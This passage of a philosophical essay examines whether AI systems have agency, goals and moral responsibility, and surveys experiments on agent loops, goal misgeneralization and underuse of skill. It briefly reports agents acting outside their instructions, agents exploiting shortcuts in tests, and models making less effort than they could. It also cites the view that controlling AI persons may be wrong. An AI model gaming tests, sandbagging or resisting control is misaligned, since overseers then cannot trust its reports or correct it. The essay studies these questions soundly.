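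3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models lack both intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to regard their actions as their own.
5. So language models are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Premise 1 explains why we blame someone who deliberately deceives a friend but not someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. It explains blame for carelessness less well. If the nurse forgot to tape the drawer on Monday, she had not committed herself to leaving it open, yet we may blame her. Keshet could answer that the nurse had committed herself to looking after her patients and failed to keep that commitment. This is reasonable, but it means that the premise is about what sort of agent the nurse is, and that a blameworthy act need not itself express a commitment.

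Keshet explains premise 2 with a thermometer that shows 22°C. The reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and a wrong reading is a malfunction rather than a mistake like a person's false belief that there is a dog in the yard. But Dretske's bird, which learns to avoid poisonous butterflies, seems to be mistaken when it avoids a harmless lookalike, whether or not anyone interprets its brain. If learning can give a bird's internal states a meaning of their own, we need a reason to think that training couldn't do the same for a machine. Dretske excluded the thermostat because of how an engineer had wired it, but nobody connects the parts of a language model in that way.

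A compatibilist can accept premise 3, because Keshet holds that free will depends on ownership of one's actions and responsiveness to reasons, and that it does not require indeterminism.

The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 4, and sampling bears on that premise. A language model produces text one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a further procedure usually draws one at random. Asked whether to break a certain promise, a model might give "No" a probability of 0.7 and "Yes" 0.3. If we asked it many times, about three answers in ten would begin with "Yes". Keshet says this variety is not a sign of choice, because "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship".

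That is correct, and Ayer would have agreed, but it shows only that the draw isn't a choice. Users can often remove the draw by having the system always take the most probable token, and the question of whether the system chooses remains. We should ask why "No" received 0.7. If the user adds that keeping the promise would put a child in danger, and the probability of "No" falls to 0.02, the system has responded to a relevant consideration before any random draw.

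Keshet replies to compatibilists that statistical correlations, not responsiveness to reasons, govern such behaviour. But a system could respond to reasons by means of correlations it had learned, just as a person does by means of neurons. To rule this out, we would need evidence that the correlations fail to track the reasons. Keshet also says that developers don't use sampling in training, which is true of the first stage, in which a model learns to predict human-written text. But developers usually then train the model by reinforcement learning, sampling its responses and rewarding the better ones.

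Keshet is more persuasive about commitment. A model might produce a statement that people ought to keep their promises, and later a justification for breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two. People contradict themselves too, but we expect them to withdraw one of the claims when somebody points this out. We could test whether a particular model would do so. A commitment must also last, and a model that keeps no record of yesterday's conversation can't keep a promise it made then. The kind of memory Martela describes would remove that obstacle. Keshet would still ask whether the record meant anything to the machine, and holds that no similarity in behaviour could establish that it did. On that view, no test of what models do could refute premise 4, but examples of models contradicting themselves can't do much to support it either.

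### Adapting when actions have different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would change its policy, the rule that determines what it does in each situation, if its actions had different effects. Experimenters can apply this definition without deciding what a machine's states mean to it. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit does qualify, since it would change them if it learned that its customers cared more about price.

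Their main example is a mouse on the middle square of three. It can go left or right, but the ground is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and on the opposite square with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

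The mouse has a 0.70 chance of getting the cheese if it tries to go right, and only a 0.30 chance if it tries to go left. These chances swap if someone puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, or if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips three times in four. In either case, an agent would switch to going left. A clockwork mouse that always turned right would have done equally well at first, but it would not switch.

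Because the mouse needs a chance to find out about the change, Kenton and colleagues let it learn from repeated trials and look at its policy after it has finished learning. Their definition is therefore less demanding than the psychologists' test of outcome devaluation. A rat that relies on stored values fails that test, but it counts as an agent under their definition because it would stop pressing the lever after enough disappointing outcomes.

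A script that emails customers a reminder every Friday isn't an agent, because it would go on sending the reminders even if a fault made each one cancel the customer's order. Kenton and colleagues say a thermostat isn't an agent either, because it would not adapt if someone changed the heater so that it cooled the room. But its designers would probably have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat *together with* the process that created it does count as an agent. One could say something similar about an insect with a closed program, which might be unable to adapt by itself although natural selection could adapt its descendants.

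Kenton and colleagues extend this treatment to systems trained by reinforcement learning. A network's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds, often stop changing once training ends. The researchers conclude that the training process is an agent but the trained policy generally is not.

Some networks can correct their mistakes without any change to their weights. Suppose two networks with frozen weights each steer a toy boat, and someone swaps the wires so that the command "left" turns the boat right. The first network receives only the boat's present position, and it steers into the bank every time. The second also receives a record of its recent commands and their results, so it makes two wrong turns and then steers correctly.

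If the second network's policy is the complete rule that assigns a command to every possible record, the network has not adapted its policy, because that rule hasn't changed. But by that standard people might never adapt either. We could in principle describe a person by a single rule that assigned a response to every history they might have, and that rule would stay the same however much they learned. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents because people usually adapt when suitably informed about the effects of their actions, for instance in words. If a language model with frozen weights also adapts when it receives a message saying that a command now has a different effect, it should count as an agent for the same reason.

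Whether adaptation indicates agency depends partly on what the system adapts to. In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) points out that language models can also change their behaviour because of irrelevant features of a prompt. Ward therefore ties agency to adapting *robustly*, in a range of general environments, in pursuit of coherent goals.

The table applies List's account and Kenton and colleagues' definition to five machines, including some on which they gave no verdict.

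| Machine | List | Kenton and colleagues, machine alone | Kenton and colleagues, with the process that made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | Yes |
| Script that sends reminders | No | No | Yes, if its programmer would have written it differently |
| Chess computer | No, though his remarks about complexity suggest otherwise | Only if it can take in a change in the rules | Yes |
| Frozen network that receives only the boat's position | Doubtful | No | Yes |
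| Frozen language model with memory and tools | Possibly; Martela would say yes | Yes, so far as it adapts when informed | Yes |

### Whether anyone can measure a goal

Both accounts assume there is a fact about whether a system has a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure this objectively. They mainly criticise a method by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, which scores a system by how well we can predict its behaviour if we assume it is pursuing a given goal as well as possible. A mouse that keeps moving towards the cheese scores highly, and one that wanders at random does not.

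Rajcic and Søgaard replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. Random wandering then reaches the black hole as well as any other behaviour would, so it looks like perfect pursuit of that goal. The method gives a score of zero when a system can't affect whether the goal is achieved, which may deal with the case. But they argue that whether the mouse "affects" the outcome depends on how we choose to model its situation.

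They also ask what the mouse's goal is. It might be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. An experimenter could test this by offering it bread, but there would always be a finer question. The same is true of people. A woman on her way to buy milk may have no settled preference between two brands, but it is still a fact that she is going out for milk and not for a newspaper. So vagueness about the details of a goal doesn't show that there is no fact about its broad outline.

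Inspecting a machine's internals may not reveal whether it has goals. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained other programs to work out from a network's weights which task it had learned. These programs did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard take this to show that networks don't encode their goals directly, though they accept that the programs may have been unsuited to the job. Sorting data points into two groups also hardly counts as a goal. The experiment is better evidence for their more modest claim that two networks can do the same thing with very different weights.

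The paper concludes that a score for goal-directedness measures only how well some model fits a system. This is awkward for List, who wants agency to be a real property of the system, since an engineer and a user may find different explanations best. But some models fit much better than others, and which ones do depends on the mouse. The paper proposes putting AI systems in realistic simulations and looking for features such as persistence, without ascribing goals to them. But an observer can't say that a system persisted without saying what it was trying to do, which ascribes a goal to it.

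### Rigid preferences as a mark of agency

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, want regulators to measure and limit how much agency an AI system has. They propose three dimensions of agency. *Independent operation* is how far a system can proceed without human oversight. *Goal persistence* is how steadily it pursues a goal, changing its strategy when one approach fails. *Preference rigidity* is how consistently it keeps the same preferences and decision patterns across tasks. On this view, a more rigid system has more agency. The wind-up toy that marches against a wall, by contrast, seems to have none because it is rigid.

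Most of the conflict disappears if we separate ends from means, as James did when he compared Romeo with iron filings drawn to a magnet. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he looks for another way to reach her. Goal persistence, as Boddy and Joseph define it, also combines a fixed end with a variable path. A firm preference about what to achieve is compatible with changing strategy, because it gives the system a reason to try another path. A system whose preferences changed every few seconds would hardly pursue anything.

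Some of the conflict remains, because Boddy and Joseph's definition of preference rigidity also covers favouring "certain solution approaches" regardless of what the task requires, which is rigidity about means. A program that always books trains through the same website, even when the site is down, shouldn't get a higher score for agency as a result. Boddy and Joseph call their dimensions a starting point, and they could improve this one by restricting it to rigidity about ends.

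Even rigidity about ends is a doubtful measure of how much agency something has. A woman who gives up a plan on learning that it would hurt her neighbour is no less an agent than one who carries on. But she is easier to stop, and Boddy and Joseph are mainly concerned with AI systems that resist control. The milk program is worrying for a regulator because no announcement about the school will change its goal. So preference rigidity makes sense as a measure of risk, as long as we don't assume that being harder to control makes something more of an agent.

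Boddy and Joseph hope to read all three dimensions from a model's internal activity while it runs, and to turn each up or down with "agency sliders". They present this as a hypothesis. Rajcic and Søgaard's failure to identify goals from weights doesn't refute it, because Boddy and Joseph would examine activity within a given model rather than compare weights across a thousand models. But the sliders would have to distinguish a firm goal from a favourite method, which the present definition doesn't do.

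### Responsibility and moral status

A machine that passes List's tests isn't necessarily open to blame. He holds that moral responsibility requires the capacity for moral thought as well as free will. He thinks that great apes probably have free will but that non-human animals largely lack the capacity for moral thought. Keshet would leave responsibility for language models with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use them. The two views have the same practical consequence for the milk program. If it ran up large bills after the school had closed, we should look for the person who installed it without a way to stop it. That person resembles the nurse on Monday, who knew about the danger and had time to act. We can hold the installer responsible and still regard the program as an agent, just as we can hold an owner responsible for what her dog has done and still regard the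 dog as an agent.

Agency might also affect what we owe to machines. In 2024, Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* that companies should prepare for the possibility that some AI systems will soon matter morally in their own right. They thought a system could matter in this way if it was conscious or if it was *robustly agentic*, meaning roughly that it could set and pursue goals using its own beliefs, desires and intentions.

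The argument from agency requires a demanding sense of "agency", because if adapting to changed effects were enough, we might owe something to a toy boat. It also requires a reason to think that frustrating a goal can harm a system that feels nothing. When the caretaker unplugs the milk program, its goal goes unfulfilled, but it is hard to see how this is bad for the program. Someone could reply that people care about what happens after their deaths, so fulfilling a desire may matter even if the one who had it never feels the difference. But those people have had feelings, which may be partly why we find their wishes important. List's account doesn't settle whether such harm is possible, because he deliberately separates free will from consciousness.

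Ward treats agency as only one of three necessary conditions for being a person. The other two are the ability to ascribe mental states to others and self-awareness, which includes the ability to evaluate and change one's own goals. Ward found the evidence about language models inconclusive overall, and in 2025 knew of no tests for whether they can evaluate and change their goals. Ward adds that if some AI systems are persons, it may be wrong to try to control them. The milk program would score highly on Boddy and Joseph's measure of preference rigidity, but it would not be a person under Ward's conditions because it cannot evaluate whether buying milk is still worth doing.

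## What experiments show about rigid behaviour in machines

The milk program is imaginary, but researchers can look for the same fault in real systems by changing the circumstances and checking whether the behaviour changes too. If it doesn't, the behaviour alone won't show which of several explanations is right. The milk program might keep ordering after the school closes because it can't cancel orders, which would be a lack of skill. It might have failed to process the announcement, which would be a failure of receptivity (recognising reasons). Or it might have inferred that nobody would drink the milk and ordered it anyway, which would be a failure of reactivity (acting on reasons).

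### Finding a way past obstacles

In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation introduced a set of puzzle games without instructions. Players have to work out the controls, the goal and the obstacles by trial and error. People can solve all of the games. When the test appeared in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI system was 0.50 per cent. By September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 per cent on comparable terms.

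The same model scored 99.9 per cent with a different *harness*, the software that supplies a model with information and carries out its commands. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves, while the other keeps the model's reasoning from earlier moves and condenses the record when it gets long. The title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, is half right. The harness accounts for the difference between the two scores, but the model still had to solve the puzzles.

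Most of the failures under the standard harness don't show that the model couldn't solve the puzzles, or that it was rigid. A player that tries a blocked path, loses all trace of having tried it and tries again will look rigid, but it lacks information. Under the standard harness, raising the model's reasoning effort from medium to maximum raised its score from 38.6 to 62.7 per cent. With its earlier reasoning preserved, it scored over 98 per cent at both settings. Perhaps the model had spent much of the extra effort working out again what it had lost. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) makes a similar claim about an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game where no leading model had got beyond the first level, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

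Random trial and error would also get past many obstacles eventually, so the number of moves a player needs matters. Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, so it must have learned a lot from each move or started with very good guesses.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with the more generous harness in results ARC Prize released in December. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) had reported the same score in November, along with users' complaints about the model's faults. This score is not comparable with the 0.50 per cent from March, because both the model and the harness have changed.

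Experiments with robots show more clearly that skill and flexibility don't always go together. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong describes a test in which nine language models controlled a simulated humanoid robot. They had five practice runs at each task and then faced rooms with different layouts and lighting. All nine steered the robot round the packages in a warehouse without moving any. None got any laundry into the washing machine, mainly because they grasped things so badly. Whenever a model put a box on a shelf, the robot had pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers. This method got round the obstacle of the robot's own clumsiness, but the models may have settled on it during practice.

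### Doing the same thing again

Fabre's wasp went back into her burrow just after leaving it. Language-model agents, which carry out long tasks by sending commands to other programs, often repeat themselves in a similar way. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counted how often an agent sent an identical command at least three times in a row. One model did so in 12.4 per cent of its runs and another in 28.9 per cent. The second model also kept restating the same plan in 55.3 per cent of runs, compared with 3.6 per cent for the first. Some of the repeated commands may have been sensible, because the count doesn't depend on what they achieved. One agent, for example, entered "HEAD NORTH" three times, which could be the right way to go three steps north.

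Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, use a stricter definition, in which an agent is in a *loop* if it repeats an earlier command and gets exactly the same result, so it learns nothing. One agent was supposed to find an unvisited server, mark it as visited and then look for the next. It ran the search three times without marking anything and got the same server each time.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so agents on long tasks often replace older parts of their record with a summary. Loops become much more common after this replacement. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, on tasks that require many commands.

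| Condition | Tasks with a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 29.0% | 31.7% |
| Summarised record | 57.3% | 25.1% |
| Summarised record, with a blocker that refuses repeated commands | 46.7% | 25.3% |
| Summarised record, after training against loops | 6.1% | 25.9% |

Chen and colleagues tested why summaries have this effect by preparing two versions of the agent's record at each of 300 moments when it was about to act. One version included the agent's last completed command and the result, and the other left them out. The agent repeated the command in 3.3 per cent of trials when the record included it and 48.8 per cent when it didn't. So a good deal of this repetition happens because the agent lacks the information that it has already searched, not because it disregards that information.

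Missing information can't explain the loops that occur with a full record, but a small chance of a lapse at each step might. With a full record, Qwen3-8B took about twelve steps per task, which gave it eleven chances to repeat the previous step. If it did so 3.3 per cent of the time, about 31 per cent of tasks (1 − 0.967¹¹) would contain at least one repeat, close to the 29.0 per cent in the table. The match may be partly luck, since the 3.3 per cent comes from summarised records and the calculation treats the steps as independent.

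However, some agents evidently did get stuck, since occasional lapses don't explain the worst runs. With summarised records, runs that contained any loop had 6.5 useless repeats on average. If that many repeats had occurred at random, they would have affected nearly every run, but more than four runs in ten had none.

There is also some evidence of a failure of reactivity, since the agent's behaviour didn't change even when the relevant information was available. In a quarter of the summarised runs, the agent repeated a command that was still in its record word for word. The blocker refused such commands and returned the earlier result, yet the agent went on proposing them in 71.3 per cent of tasks, about as often as without the blocker. But the agent may not have registered the information in its record, in which case the failure would be one of receptivity.

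Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tried to separate these explanations in six very small language models. Gumaan measured each model's probability of writing a certain faulty command, out of four possible commands, before and after the record showed that command failing. The record of the failure raised the average probability from 0.06 to 0.54.

Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement. Most of the effect remained, and Gumaan attributes 83 per cent of it to the presence of the command in the text, which the models tended to copy. When the task was to repair a program, the error messages pushed the models slightly away from the faulty code, but the tendency to copy it was stronger. Adding an instruction not to repeat failed commands didn't help. Replacing the command with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76 per cent of the effect.

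These results seem to conflict with those of Chen and colleagues, whose agent, Qwen3-8B, repeated itself less when the record showed what it had done. Model size probably explains part of the difference, since Gumaan found that larger models copied less and tested none with more than 1.7 billion weights. Gumaan also supplied faulty commands that the models were unlikely to write, whereas Qwen3-8B wrote its own and tended to repeat them if the record of them disappeared. Similarly, when Gumaan let models act freely, deleting their failed attempts made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because a model given the same text again tends to respond in the same way.

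Chen and colleagues reduced loops by pairing each of a model's useless repeats with the first later action that ended the loop, then training the model to prefer that action. Loops became rare, but Qwen3-8B solved hardly any more tasks, so most of its failures must have had a sufficient cause other than looping. The larger Qwen3-32B went from solving 37.7 per cent of tasks to 44.8 per cent after similar training, which suggests that loops had kept it from solving some tasks it was otherwise able to solve.

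### Pursuing a cue that has lost its value

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through levels. The agents earned a reward for reaching a coin, which during training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agents still usually ran to the right-hand end, jumping over the obstacles as well as before.

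These agents were skilled and flexible about means. It is less clear that they were insensitive to a loss of value, because reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level had always earned the same reward during training, so the agents had no evidence about which mattered. In outcome devaluation experiments, the experimenters at least know what reward the rat received for its work.

A language model can receive this kind of information in words. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move through grids towards a goal. Reflecting or rotating the grids made no significant difference to how well it did, so it didn't share the CoinRun agents' fault of favouring one direction. It also succeeded every time in grids where it had to fetch a key to open a locked door blocking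 the way.

The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. It had the relevant information, since it was given a description of the whole grid and instructions explaining what keys and doors were for. In most runs it used that information and left the key alone. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the exceptions come from an association, learned in training, between keys and making progress in games. If so, seeing the key prompted the model to pick it up, much as sitting in a cinema prompts people with a strong popcorn habit to eat popcorn.

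In another test, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key 67.3 per cent of the time. This shows a preference but not necessarily a mistake, because the path with the key was no longer than the other. The model reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of runs, compared with 75.5 per cent in otherwise identical grids without a key, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

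### Using less skill than one has

A system can also fall short of a goal without pursuing anything else, simply by making less use of its skills than it could. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure this with the ratio

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of skills − random score).

Suppose a model would build a tower 15 centimetres high by choosing at random and 18 centimetres high by using its skills fully. If it builds one 17 centimetres high, its goal-directedness is two thirds, because it gained two of the three centimetres its skills could add. The score measures how fully a model uses the skills it has, so a model with poor skills can still score 1.

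In one of their tasks, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but measurements were typically off by 10 per cent. If one block is 9 centimetres high and the other 9.5, a single measurement of each will make the shorter block look taller about 35 per cent of the time. Averaging nine measurements of each reduces this to about 13 per cent.

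Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in the spring of 2025. All of them took fewer measurements per block when building something than when they only had to state a block's height. In a harder task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. If what it wrote reflects what guided it, this is receptivity without reactivity, as in the student who knows she ought to stay at home the night before her exam but goes out anyway.

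Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it", though they were still well short of what its skills allowed. It built worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter. The second instruction is a crude outcome devaluation test, and the model in effect passed it, because less effort is the right response if the answer really doesn't matter.

Even without such an instruction, a model may have had an incentive to take few measurements. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained it to finish promptly and keep its answers short, which could compete with the task as tiredness does for a person. Newer models from 2026 might also behave differently.

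Arghal and colleagues tested another explanation for the model's poor performance, that it might make wrong moves because it represents the grid incorrectly. They trained a separate program to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's internal activity, and the program identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed map. Those moves look like mistakes about where things were, made in pursuit of the right goal.

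A wrong move that fits a wrong map is suggestive, but the fit can be luck, especially when there are only four directions and more than one may be right. The model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than they fitted the map, which is odd if the map shows what the model relied on. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity one layer at a time, its moves didn't change. They leave open whether the map influences what the model does.

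### Reasons against pursuing the goal

Investigations in 2026 found AI agents that were flexible in how they pursued their goals but acted outside their instructions. This behaviour is hard to attribute to a lack of skill, but the agents may have failed either to recognise the reasons against it or to act on those reasons.

The robot test included a small experiment of this kind with a breakable dish. Seven of the nine models broke it at least once, although they had been told it was fragile. The most likely explanation is a lack of skill, because the models had put only five dishes in the rack in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. A better test would let a robot move the dish either by a slow method it had mastered or by a quicker one that risked breaking the dish. We could then see whether the word "fragile" affected its choice.

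### Sound routines and practised flexibility

Some of what looks like rigidity in these experiments may be good policy. Before Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, 29.9 per cent of its repeated commands returned something new, as reloading a tracking page can show that a parcel has shipped. A rule against repeating commands would have prevented these useful repeats too. After training, 69.8 per cent of repeats returned something new, so the model had mostly given up the useless ones and hadn't just replaced one fixed rule with another. The CoinRun agents' policy of running to the right had likewise worked in every level they had trained on. We need to know how well a routine usually works before we count it as a fault, as with the wasp's visits to her burrow.

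The opposite mistake is to credit a system with general flexibility when it has only practised on similar cases. ARC Prize keeps some of its games hidden so that nobody can train a model to memorise them, but a developer could still train one on games of the same kind. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that some researchers attribute Astra's record scores to heavy optimisation of its prompts. It also reports ARC Prize's warning that closed, predictable puzzles don't capture the complexity of the real world. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, repeat a more general complaint that agents often exploit shortcuts in tests and that evaluations seldom detect this.

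Flexibility learned from similar cases is still real. Ryle's mountaineer had presumably crossed icy rocks before, and Dretske thought behaviour counted as an agent's own only if it came from learning. But such learning limits what we can infer about unfamiliar cases. After training only on loops from one set of tasks, Qwen3-8B looped in 6.4 per cent of web-research tasks, down from 22.4 per cent. Even a version trained on a wider range looped in 83.5 per cent of tasks in a simulated science laboratory, down from 96.5 per cent.

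GPT-OSS-20B may have learned in training to associate keys with progress, which would help it fetch a key for a locked door but also draw it towards a key when there was no door. Researchers could check by replacing the key with an object that has no such associations and explaining in the instructions what it opens. If the model still fetched the object for the door, and left it alone once the door was gone, we would have better evidence that it was responding to what the object was for.
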